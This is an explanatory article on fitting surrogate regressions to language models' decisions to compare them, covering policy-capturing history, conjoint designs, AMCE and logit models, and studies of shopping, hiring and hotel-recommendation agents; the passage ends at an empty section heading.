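# Surrogate regression models for comparing how language models decide

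## What a surrogate regression is and where the method comes from

A surrogate regression is a simple statistical model that a researcher fits to the decisions of a more complicated system, so that its coefficients show how much each feature of a case influenced the decision. Researchers can use it to compare how two large language models decide without examining the internals of either. The researcher gives both models the same decision problems, records their answers, fits the same equation to each set of answers and compares the coefficients.

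For example, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock web shop and had three language models buy one product at a time from pages of eight. They shuffled the positions and randomly altered the prices, star ratings and review counts, over nearly four thousand pages per model, and then fitted the same regression to each model's purchases. The coefficient on the star rating was 4.9 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 8.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These coefficients are in log-odds, so an extra 0.1 stars multiplies the odds of a purchase by e^0.49, or about 1.6, with Claude Sonnet 4, and by e^0.83, or about 2.3, with GPT-4.1. A product that either model would otherwise buy 10% of the time rises to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 20.3% with GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 gives more weight to ratings but does not react more strongly to everything on the page, since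 the two models' coefficients on price are almost identical (−1.62 and −1.61).

### The basic terms

A *case* is one decision problem shown to a model, here a page of eight listings. Its *attributes* are the features the researcher varies, such as price and rating. The *surrogate* is the fitted equation, and an attribute's *weight* is its coefficient in that equation.

*Fidelity* is how well the surrogate predicts the language model's own decisions. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, who work with ordinary machine-learning models, measure it with a version of the familiar R²:

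R² = 1 − Σ(mᵢ − sᵢ)² / Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²

Here mᵢ is the output of the complicated model on case i, sᵢ is the surrogate's prediction of that output, and m̄ is the average output. Researchers compute this measure on the data used for fitting and again on fresh data. The fresh data give the better test, because a regression with enough terms can match almost any data it was fitted to. When the outcome is a choice among products, researchers usually report a "pseudo R²", which compares how probable the observed choices are under the regression with how probable they are under a baseline that ignores the attributes. In the shopping study, the pseudo R² ranged from 0.42 to 0.51. If fidelity is poor, there is little reason to treat the weights as facts about the language model.

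Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate reproduces a model's decisions, whether or not those decisions are correct. Suppose a language model screens loan applications. A regression of its approvals on the applicants' attributes is a surrogate, because it shows which attributes affect the model's decisions. A regression of actual repayments on the same attributes shows what predicts repayment, so it is not a surrogate. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fit both kinds to the same data to audit commercial risk scores, and call the regression on outcomes the "outcome model" and the surrogate the "mimic model". In the shopping study, a regression on correct answers was impossible because no product on the page was the correct one to buy.

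*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) divides surrogates mainly into global and local ones. A global surrogate is one equation for all the cases, while a local surrogate describes the model's behaviour around a single case. The best-known local method, LIME, generates variations on the case and fits a small regression to the model's outputs on them, giving the closest variations the most weight. This regression can match the model's behaviour near that case more closely than any global equation. But Herbinger and colleagues point out that the same decision can receive different explanations depending on how one defines the neighbourhood around the case, and that learning how the model behaves in general would take a great many local explanations. Comparing two language models means comparing their general behaviour, so the surrogates in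 this field are mostly global.

In research on language models, "surrogate" can also mean an open model that researchers study in place of a closed one, or a language model that answers questions in place of human respondents, but those are separate subjects.

### Linear models of expert judgement

People fitted equations to other people's decisions long before language models existed. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces the idea to a 1923 agricultural article by Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, who suggested using linear models to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. Psychologists took up the idea in earnest in the 1950s. Kenneth Hammond applied Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which a judge uses cues to infer a quality that cannot be observed directly, such as intelligence. One side of the lens is how the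 cues relate to the truth, and the other is how the judge uses them.

The name "policy capturing" arose from a practical problem at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas around 1960, which Joe Ward, who worked there, describes in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022). The Air Force wanted to assign people to jobs so as to maximise their total value to the service. The mathematics for this existed, but nobody could state what each person would be worth in each job. The counsellors who assigned people by hand presumably had some idea, so Ward and colleagues proposed fitting regressions to the counsellors' decisions and using the predictions as the missing values. Later they used the regressions to compare judges, as surrogate models are now used to compare language models, by clustering the equations to see how many distinct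 policies the judges followed.

Some researchers insist on distinguishing policy capturing from "judgment analysis". Tom Stewart, in comments for the Brunswik Society, describes policy capturing as just regression applied to judgments, often of artificial and unfamiliar cases, whereas judgment analysis also models the environment and requires cases that resemble the judge's real work. By that standard, the shopping study is policy capturing. The older term, policy capturing, is also still used in research on people, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) draws on it to study which features of AI responses human readers reward.

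The paper that set out what such a regression does and does not describe is Hoffman (1960), *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. Its basic model is a weighted sum,

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

where J is the judgement, each X is a piece of information and the weights A are chosen to match the judgements as closely as possible. Two judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, and then rated the same people again some days later. The best weighted sum correlated .95 with the ratings of one judge and .83 with those of the other. Neither judge agreed perfectly with their own earlier ratings, though (the correlations were .88 and .84), and no equation can predict the part of a judgement that changes from one day to the next. After a correction for this inconsistency, the weighted sum accounted for essentially everything systematic in the ratings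 of the more predictable judge. For the other judge it left about 18% of the variance unexplained. The same limit applies to a language model that gives different answers to the same case.

Hoffman then argued that even if a formula predicts a judge's ratings perfectly, one cannot claim to have discovered the judge's mental process. Suppose the formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY) predicts the ratings. The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so for positive values X + Y predicts them exactly as well. The first formula involves squaring, multiplying and taking a root, while the second involves a single addition, but no one could tell from the judge's ratings which one the judge used.

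The word "paramorphic" comes from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula, calcium carbonate, but different crystal structures. The formula is a correct and useful description of both minerals, but it is incomplete because it doesn't distinguish between them. Hoffman considered a regression on judgements to be correct, useful and incomplete in the same way.

In the same paper, a counselling psychologist rated people's sociability from eight personality-test scores and described at length how they did it. They said that some scores mattered only in pairs, and only when both were extreme, while scores near the average counted for little. Hoffman built an equation to match that description, with products and curved terms, and its results correlated .88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum of the eight scores correlated .91. Hoffman hints that the psychologist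 was really just adding up scores and overestimated the subtlety of their own judgment, but concedes that one person proves little.

But a good linear fit is weak evidence about how the judge arrived at the answer. Dawes argues that weighted sums predict well wherever each attribute pushes the outcome in one direction, whatever the values of the others. Many processes meet that condition, including many that involve no adding, so a good linear fit is fairly easy to get.

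Ten years later, *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested whether such equations could be more accurate than the people they modelled. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Goldberg regressed each clinician's ratings on the 11 scores, then compared both the ratings and the equation's predictions with the patients' diagnoses. The typical clinician's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses and the typical equation's predictions .31, although no equation had been fitted to the diagnoses. The difference is small, but by Dawes's count the equation did better than the clinician in 26 of the 29 cases. The usual explanation is that clinicians apply their own policy inconsistently, and the regression keeps the policy while removing the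 inconsistency.

The equations are useful for making better diagnoses but less so for describing the clinicians, because they beat the clinicians by departing from their judgements. The typical equation correlated only about .77 with the ratings it was meant to reproduce. Goldberg did not doubt that such models could predict judgement, but he thought that colleagues had "probably somewhat inappropriately" used them to explain it.

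### From clinicians to language models

Attributes of real patients or applicants tend to be correlated. Hoffman gives the example of judging someone's intelligence from their school marks and their father's IQ. Because the two are correlated, it is hard to tell from a regression which one the judge relied on. Conjoint experiments, which market researchers developed in the 1970s and political scientists later adopted, address this problem by using invented cases. The researcher draws the attributes of each product or candidate at random, so that over many cases a high price is as likely to appear with a good rating as with a bad one. Each weight can then be read as the causal effect of changing that attribute on the choice. The usual regression for such data, the conditional logit, dates from a 1974 paper by the economist Daniel McFadden. Allouah and colleagues fitted it to their shopping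 models' choices.

Machine learning came to surrogates separately, through distillation. Engineers who wanted smaller, faster copies of large models ran data through the large model and trained a small one to imitate its outputs. If a person can read the small model, as with a regression or a short decision tree, it can also serve as an explanation of the large one. Auditors of proprietary systems often could not submit new cases and had to work with whatever past decisions they could obtain. Tan and colleagues designed their method for that situation.

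That restriction mostly doesn't apply to language models. A case is a piece of text or a screenshot, and anyone with access to a model can submit thousands of them, with attributes drawn at random as in a conjoint experiment. They can then submit the same set to a competitor's model. Hoffman's judges rated 100 or 150 people each, probably about as many as one could ask of them.

### What a comparison can claim

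A well-run comparison supports the claim that, for a particular set of cases and instructions, changing an attribute affected one model's choices more than the other's. This claim is about behaviour, which is enough for many purposes. For example, a seller deciding whether to cut prices or seek better reviews does not need to know how the shopping agent works internally.

Hoffman went further and held that science required only prediction from such a model, whether or not it resembled anything inside the judge. That was a reasonable position in 1960, when, as the paper notes, physiological methods had revealed little about thinking. It is harder to defend for language models, because researchers can record their internal states whenever the weights are public. Where researchers have done so, the models' answers have been an unreliable guide to those states. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented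 but misread*, asked six open-weight models, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A surrogate fitted to those answers would give a negligible or even reversed weight to information that the model held.

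This matters especially when comparing models. In Laubrock's authorship task, assistant training made answers worse on average, mainly by changing how the models turned what they represented into an answer. Two models can therefore have quite different regression weights while representing much the same things. Hoffman's algebra also implies that two models with identical regression weights may compute their decisions in different ways.

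A low weight can mean either that the model failed to register the attribute or that it registered it but gave it little influence. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) separates the two by asking models directly to identify a cue and, separately, altering the cue while holding everything else fixed to measure how far the final judgement moves. Across 500 constructed scenarios, a model that could identify a cue did not necessarily use it to the same degree. How much a model used a cue also depended on how the information was presented, so a weight is specific to the format and instructions as well as to the model.

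An estimated effect also applies only to a range of values. Allouah and colleagues changed prices and ratings enough to affect the choices but not so much that the products were no longer recognisably the same, and they describe their measured effects as holding within that distribution. The 8.3 for GPT-4.1 is a good guide to how another tenth of a star affects an ordinary listing. Finding the effect for a product at a hundredth of the usual price, or one with a single star, would require another experiment.

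## Building the cases and collecting the decisions

The more strongly two attributes are correlated, the less precisely a regression can estimate their separate weights, and when the correlation is perfect it cannot separate them at all. For example, if each extra year of experience on a freelance marketplace always adds €20 to a developer's daily rate, a weight of 1 per year on experience alone predicts exactly the same decisions as a weight of 0.05 per euro on the rate alone. The researcher cannot tell which is right by collecting more data of the same kind. When the correlation r is imperfect, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the attributes were uncorrelated. At r = 0.9 that factor is 5.3, so the researcher needs over five times as many cases for the same precision.

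Conjoint experiments avoid the problem by varying each attribute independently. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto argued for using them in political science. Classical survey experiments in that field could show that a description of a person changed people's answers, but not which part of the description did so.

### Full factorial, random and trade-off-only designs

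A full factorial design contains every combination of attribute levels. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) described applicants by gender, race, age, citizenship and education, with two levels each, giving 2⁵ = 32 profiles. Each of 18 language models rated the profiles ten times for a loan, a job interview and a flat. Every level of one attribute appears equally often with every combination of the others, so the weight on education is the average rating of profiles with a degree minus the average rating of those without. Researchers can also estimate every interaction, such as whether a degree counts for more with older applicants than with younger ones.

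The drawback is the number of combinations. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, described hotels by seven attributes with two or three levels each, which gives 432 possible hotels and over 120 billion possible sets of five. Instead of using every set, they drew the levels at random and showed the same 3,024 sets to each of twelve models. A random design estimates average effects well but interactions less well. Before collecting any data, they calculated that the smallest effect they could reliably detect was about 2.3 percentage points for the guest rating and about 5.4 points for the interaction between the rating and the number of reviews.

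The usual target of such a design is the average marginal component effect (AMCE). In the notation of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), it comes to

AMCE = Σ [Ȳ(ℓ, a) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, a)] × π(a)

where ℓ and ℓ₀ are the two levels under comparison, a is a combination of all the other attributes, Ȳ is the probability of choosing the option and π(a) is how often that combination occurs. The standard method assumes that earlier cases do not influence later ones and that the order of the options makes no difference. With a language model, the researcher can secure the first assumption by starting a new conversation for every case. The second often fails, which is why order needs its own treatment below.

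Random draws also produce many easy cases, in which one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute. With two options, four attributes and three equally likely levels per attribute, this happens in three in eight pairs of distinct options. These cases provide little information about how a model trades one attribute against another, so in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) kept only pairs in which each option was better on at least one attribute.

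A trade-off-only design gets more information out of each case, but it makes the attributes slightly correlated. An option that is better on one attribute must be worse on another, which in the four-attribute example produces a correlation of about −0.19 between any two attribute differences. A regression can easily account for this, but a simple comparison of choice rates no longer isolates the effect of one attribute. The design also leaves out cases where one option is worse on everything, which are a useful check because a model that often picks that option is probably not reading the cases properly. When Baig and colleagues dropped the sets in which one hotel beat another on every attribute, the effects of rating and price moved by about 2.4 percentage points, so two studies of the same model could differ by that much because of the design alone.

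### A full factorial study of hiring

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, built one of the largest full factorial studies of a language model. They work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, and took their attribute levels from its real profiles. Each invented profile described a full-stack developer in France by skills, experience, daily rate, working arrangements, reputation on the platform, past employers, education and a first name that suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. They report 10,800 profiles. (The levels listed in their appendix multiply to 21,600, exactly twice that, so the crossing was perhaps not quite complete.)

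The project descriptions, or briefs, also varied in the recruiter's gender, the size of the firm, remote work and working hours. Each had two levels, which gives 16 briefs, and pairing every brief with each of the 10,800 candidates gives 172,800 pairs. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the probability of hiring for each pair three times, from 0 to 10, with a short justification. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the three scores and fitted an ordinary linear regression to the averages. Each weight is the change in score relative to a reference candidate, a European man with a master's degree, a strong reputation and a perfect match to the brief.

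| Change from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the brief requires | −2.25 |
| No track record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the brief requires presence | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the budget | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
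| More experience than required | +0.07 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 (not significant) |
| Arab man's name | +0.001 (not significant) |

The linear model's R² was 0.90. A random forest, which can capture interactions and curved relationships, reached 0.93 on the same data. Both figures describe the cases used for fitting, but with ten attributes and 172,800 pairs, the linear model has little room to overfit. A weighted sum therefore reproduces most of what Gemini 2.0 Flash did here.

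The near-zero effects of names are averages. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested whether the other weights changed with the name, and found that they did. A candidate with an Arab man's name scored 0.026 points lower than the reference when everything else matched, and lost a further 0.068 points for having no track record, but the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller. These differences nearly cancel in the average. Women's profiles showed a similar mixture, with Gemini 2.0 Flash penalising them more for charging too little and less for charging too much.

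Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups, which seems too strong. The 0.071 points are about 3% of the experience penalty, scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, and a sample this large can make very small differences statistically significant. Still, treatment can be unequal even when the average is zero, and a full factorial design makes it possible to check for this.

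### Why both models need the same cases

The hiring study covers only Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it can't show whether these weights are specific to that model. A comparison would require a second model to score the same profiles against the same briefs, in French, with the same instructions, scale and number of repetitions. Weights from a study with a different setup wouldn't be comparable. The 18 models Chupilkin tested rated women 0.37 points out of 100 higher than men for a job interview, while Gemini 2.0 Flash showed almost no average difference. But Chupilkin wrote in English, stated the applicant's gender outright and used a job in logistics, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

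The range of levels matters as much as the wording. Gemini 2.0 Flash penalised daily rates above the €400 budget and also rates below it, apparently because a low rate suggested inexperience. A study that tested only rates from €300 to €400 would find that charging more helps, while one that tested only €400 to €500 would find the opposite. A straight line fitted to the whole range could be nearly flat.

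The AMCE also depends on the mix of the other attributes, because it averages over them. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) points out that researchers have overlooked this dependence and that most experiments make every profile equally likely. Baig and colleagues found that a high guest rating counted for more when a hotel had many reviews. Suppose a top rating adds 40 percentage points for hotels with many reviews and 20 for hotels with few. If half the hotels have many reviews, the AMCE is 30 points. If nine in ten do, it is 38. A researcher who tested one model on each set would report an eight-point difference even if the models were identical.

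The choice of attributes can affect the estimated weights. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) argues that the salience of some attributes can induce correlation among attributes that the researcher varied independently. If so, adding a badge attribute to every profile could change the weight on experience, even if the two vary independently.

The cases don't have to be realistic. Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately gave up realism, so their cases include beginners who charge senior rates. A shared set of artificial cases still gives a fair comparison between two models on that set. It may not predict how the models would differ on real applicants, because the difference between them can depend on the mix of cases.

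Cases can also end up unequal by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models for racial and gender bias in hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the name. To check whether wording mattered, they reran part of the hiring study with rephrased instructions on a smaller set of applications. The rule that assigned names to this set gave the Black names weaker applications, with an average baseline rating of 2.96, against 3.39 for the White names. As a result, one version of the instructions appeared to lower the ratings of applicants with Black names by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The effect fell to −0.01 when Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications. They were comparing groups of applicants, but a comparison of models could go wrong in the same way.

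### Option order, labels and wording

If the expensive hotel always came first, a model that tends to choose the first option would seem unaffected by high prices. Researchers can prevent this by counterbalancing, which means showing each option equally often in each position. With two options, they can present every pair in both orders. With more, they can use random order or a balanced schedule. Position then has no systematic relation to price or quality, and the regression can include it as a separate term. Position effects vary so much between models that an unbalanced design would distort some models' weights far more than others'.

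Labels need similar care. If the first option is always "A", a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the letter A. Baig and colleagues tried to separate the two by assigning letters independently of position, but their planned analysis needed the models' probabilities for each letter, and none of the models returned usable ones. The order of attributes within an option may also affect decisions, since a model might give a rating more weight because it is at the top of the card. Researchers can vary that order or at least keep it the same for all models.

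The wording of a single prompt may suit one model better than another. Baig and colleagues spread their cases evenly over nine versions of the request. The AMCEs had a standard deviation of at most 1.5 percentage points across the versions, which is small compared with the roughly 30-point effects of rating and price. But if an attribute's whole effect is one or two points, the choice of prompt could explain an apparent difference between models.

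### Scores, choices and rankings

A score gives more information per case than a choice, but models use scales differently. In Chupilkin's hiring cases, the average rating was 94.7 out of 100, and 14% of ratings were exactly 100. A model that gives a good applicant 100 cannot rate a better one higher, so its weights come out smaller than those of a model that keeps to the middle of the scale. Using weaker applicants would have left more room at the top. Choices avoid this problem because the model has to pick one option, but they don't show how close the decision was.

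The format can also change the weights. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash rank three freelancers at a time, skills became by far the most influential attribute, experience and reputation lost much of their share, and names and education gained some. These figures are shares of the total weight, so one attribute's share can grow simply because another's has shrunk.

An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. In hiring, the effect of a Black name differed between the two formats by +0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings, which the earlier benchmark did not, so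 part of the original reversal may have come from forcing the models to put equal candidates in order.

Ties caused another problem. Whenever Vohra and Ravikiran showed four copies of one application that differed only in the name, a hobby or the neighbourhood, all five models ranked them equal. These sets produced no usable data, even though changing a single attribute seems the cleanest possible test, so Vohra and Ravikiran had to estimate each attribute's effect from sets in which the quality of the applications also varied.

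Requests for an explanation are also part of the format. Their order could matter because a model that writes its reasons first can use them in reaching the answer. In the hotel study, swapping the order moved the AMCEs by at most 0.8 percentage points. This suggests that order matters little for justifications of one or two sentences, but it is weaker evidence for long ones.

### Repeated sampling, temperature and reasoning

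Language models generate text by drawing from a probability distribution over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. At zero the model should always take the most likely token, but some variation remains in practice, and 2.48% of Hoffmann's pairs received different scores across the three runs. Temperature affects the overall size of the weights in a logistic surrogate, so it has to match across models or be included in the analysis. Chupilkin left it at each provider's default, so some of the differences between those 18 models may come from the settings.

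The useful number of repetitions depends on the model. Baig and colleagues presented 108 sets five times each at a temperature of 0.7. The proprietary models they retested gave the same answer every time, while Microsoft's small Phi-3 mini gave its most common answer about 81% of the time. If a model never changes its answer, five repetitions add no information beyond the first, and the money would be better spent on new cases. Treating the repetitions as five independent observations would also make the estimates look more precise than they are.

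Some providers return the probabilities of the possible answer tokens, so one call gives the model's probability of choosing A. Otherwise, a researcher has to estimate it from repeated samples. If the true probability is 0.7, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.14. But not all providers return these probabilities, and using them for one model and samples for another measures the two with different precision, so it is safer to use sampled choices for both.

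Reasoning is harder to equalise across models. Many current models can write out intermediate steps before answering, but researchers often switch this off to save money or to get a direct judgement. Vohra and Ravikiran did so wherever they could, but the provider of Gemini 3.1 Pro did not allow it, so that model wrote an average of 327 tokens of reasoning per call while the others wrote none. When they turned reasoning on for two other models, the rating advantage of Black names in hiring fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points on the five-point scale. The intervals overlap, so this only suggests that reasoning reduces the advantage. Still, a gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models could come from the reasoning rather than the model. The best way to find out is to run each model that permits it with reasoning on and with reasoning off.

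### Refusals and unreadable answers

Even when two models receive identical cases, the researcher may not get a usable decision from both on every case, because a model may refuse to answer or answer in a form that the researcher's program cannot read. Missing answers distort the comparison most when whether an answer is missing depends on what the decision would have been.

Suppose two models have the same lending policy. They approve 80 of 100 applicants without debts and 40 of 100 with debts, so debts lower the approval rate by 40 percentage points. But one model declines to answer in half of the cases where it would have rejected an indebted applicant. That leaves 40 approvals out of 70 answers, or 57%, and debts appear to lower its approval rate by only 23 points. Anyone comparing the two would conclude that this model gives debt much less weight. The bias can also go the other way.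 If a model writes longest about close decisions and a length limit cuts off those answers, the remaining cases are mostly easy ones, and the model looks more decisive than it is.

In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) measured loss aversion, herding and other biases in five models and then excluded one, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Between 15% and 25% of its answers had inconsistent formatting, and about 8% stopped mid-sentence. Its readable answers looked broadly similar to the other models' answers, but Yee and Koh considered the failures too common to draw firm conclusions.

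A simple bound supports their caution. If a share m of the answers is missing at each of two attribute levels, the missing decisions could all have gone one way at one level and the opposite way at the other, so the effect could lie anywhere in a range of width 2m. With 8% missing, that range is 16 percentage points. With 20% missing, it is 40 points, wider than almost any difference between models that a study would hope to detect. These are worst cases, but a study cannot rule them out from the readable answers alone.

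Baig and colleagues decided in advance how to handle unreadable answers. They would repeat the request up to twice with a stricter reminder about the format, test whether the remaining failures depended on the attributes, and report worst-case bounds for any model that failed more than 5% of the time. Only 15 of 61,459 answers were unreadable, all from Phi-3 mini in a side experiment on ranking.

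Many failures are avoidable. Researchers should set an output limit that leaves room for the wordiest model and apply the same rules for reading answers to every model. Dropping an unreliable model, as Yee and Koh did, keeps the comparison between the others sound but limits it to models that comply. Chupilkin likewise analysed only models with a complete set of ratings. Where the cases mention race or gender, a model may refuse because of the attribute under study, so the results should report the refusal rate at each attribute level alongside the weights.

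## Fitting the regressions

The form of the regression depends on whether the language model scored each option, chose between two options or chose among several.

### Least squares on scores

For scores, the usual surrogate is ordinary least squares:

score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

The x's describe the case, and e is the part of the score that they do not explain. Software chooses the coefficients, the b's, that minimize the sum of the squared errors. Each coefficient is in points on the model's own scale. For a numerical attribute such as years of experience, it is the change in score per extra year. For an attribute with distinct levels, the researcher picks one level as the reference and creates a variable for each of the others, equal to 1 when the case has that level and 0 otherwise. Each coefficient is then the difference in score between that level and the reference level.

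Hoffmann and colleagues treated the daily rate this way in their hiring study, so their regression could show a penalty for rates both above and below the budget. The equation also adds effects, so a freelancer with no track record (−1.2) and closely related skills (−0.3) gets a predicted score 1.5 points below the reference candidate.

Least squares also works on yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0. The coefficients are then changes in the probability of a yes, although predictions can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Numerical scores are often more useful when the models can be asked for either format. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models assess 210 résumés in six answer formats and found that numerical scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgements did.

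### Logistic regression on the difference between two options

When a model picks one of two options, the inputs are the differences between them. If d₁ is the first option's quality minus the second's, and so on for the other attributes, the surrogate is

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ))

The expression in brackets is the log-odds of choosing the first option. One more unit of advantage on an attribute with weight w multiplies the odds by e^w, so a weight of 1 multiplies them by about 2.7. The constant b₀ captures a position effect. If it is positive, the language model favours the first option even when the two are identical. Software finds the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable.

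Suppose three models choose between products that differ only in quality and cheapness, each measured in steps, and none of them has a position effect. Offer each model a pair in which the first product is one step better in quality and one step worse in cheapness:

| Model | Weight on quality | Weight on cheapness | Log-odds for the first product | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
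| A | 2 | 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0.27 |

Model A usually chooses the better product and model C the cheaper one, because their priorities are reversed. Models A and B both weight a step of quality twice as heavily as a step of cheapness, and differ only in how noisy their choices are.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created something close to these toy models. They invented 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who is shopping for a flat, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100. A character always chose whichever of two options had the higher weighted sum. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on examples of these choices without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regressions to estimate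 the weights the models had learned.

If a language model's choices are so consistent that some weighted sum predicts all of them correctly, the estimated weights grow without limit, because scaling them up always makes the observed choices slightly more probable. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for large weights. This penalty partly determines the overall size of the weights, so it should be the same for every model in the comparison.

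### Conditional logit for several options

With more than two options, the conditional logit gives each option j a value Vⱼ = w₁x₁ⱼ + … + wₖxₖⱼ and turns the values into probabilities:

P(option j) = e^Vⱼ / (e^V₁ + e^V₂ + … + e^Vₙ)

McFadden circulated the method as a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), before publishing it. The method is based on a chooser who adds a random amount to each option's value and takes the option with the highest total. If the random amounts follow the type I extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is the formula above. Rodríguez shows in *The Conditional Logit Model* that with two options the formula reduces to the logistic regression on differences, so a weight has the same meaning in both.

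In the shopping study by Allouah and colleagues, a product's value was the sum of these terms:

- its row and column on the page
- its badges, such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick"
- the logarithm of its price
- its star rating
- the logarithm of its number of reviews
- a constant for that particular product

The constants capture the effects of features the experiment did not vary, such as the brand and the picture. Because the regressions use logarithms, the effect of a change depends on its percentage size, so doubling the price has the same effect on the odds for a stapler as for a washing machine. Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient is −1.62, so doubling the price multiplies the odds of a purchase by 2^−1.62, or about 0.325. If the model would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, it would buy it 3.5% of the time at double the price.

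Anything that is the same for every option, such as the customer's income or the wording of the request, cancels out of the formula, so this kind of regression can't estimate a weight for it. The regression can only show whether such things change the weights on the products' attributes, for example whether price matters more when the customer is poor.

The formula also implies that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available, which is sometimes unrealistic. Rodríguez gives the standard example. Half of a town's travellers take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus, and the bus passengers don't care about the colour. If the blue bus stops running, its passengers will presumably switch to the red one, leaving an even split between train and bus. The conditional logit keeps the ratio of train to red bus at two to one, so it predicts that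 a third of the blue bus's passengers will switch to the red bus and the rest to the train. A shopping page with two nearly identical listings could cause the same error.

### The average marginal component effect

The AMCE, the average effect of one attribute on the probability of a choice, does not require assuming any such equation. Hainmueller and colleagues proposed it. In their election example, the AMCE of a candidate's wealth is the difference in support between a rich candidate and an otherwise identical poor one facing the same opponent, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes.

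Nobody can test every combination directly. Hainmueller and colleagues' own election experiment had 186,624 possible candidates, and the respondents saw fewer than 2% of them. But if the researcher draws every attribute independently at random, rich and poor candidates have the same mix of other attributes and opponents on average. A simple subtraction is then an unbiased estimate:

AMCE = (share of options with the new level that the model chose) − (share of options with the reference level that it chose)

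A least-squares regression of the choices, coded 1 or 0, on the level of that attribute gives the same number. The result holds whether the chooser weighs everything up or uses a rule of thumb such as "take the cheapest". If the researcher has ruled out some combinations of attributes, the subtraction needs an adjustment. In Hainmueller and colleagues' immigration experiment, doctors always had some college education, so a raw comparison of doctors with cleaners would have mixed the effect of occupation with that of education. The adjustment is to compare occupations among immigrants with the same education and then average the results.

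Suppose that the products in the toy example have high or low quality and high or low cheapness, one step apart and all equally likely. The AMCEs in percentage points are then:

| Model | AMCE of quality | AMCE of cheapness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 17 |
| B | 23 | 11 |
| C | 17 | 36 |

Percentage points are easier to interpret than log-odds, but model B's effects are still smaller than model A's, so the AMCE does not remove the influence of choice noise.

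In surveys, the AMCE averages over respondents as well as cases. With a single language model there is only one respondent, so the average runs over the cases and the model's random variation. The standard errors need to account for the fact that choosing one option in a pair means rejecting the other, so the two rows of data contain only one decision. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend clustering the standard errors by respondent, which allows for any correlation among one person's answers. For a language model that starts afresh each time, the natural cluster is the case.

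An AMCE near zero can hide opposite effects, as with the names in the hiring study. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) gives the same warning for conjoint experiments in general. To look for such effects, researchers can calculate the effect within a subgroup of options, such as the effect of price among highly rated hotels only. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026), which examines whether artificial respondents can replace people in conjoint experiments, describes these conditional effects alongside the ordinary AMCE.

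### Separate and pooled regressions

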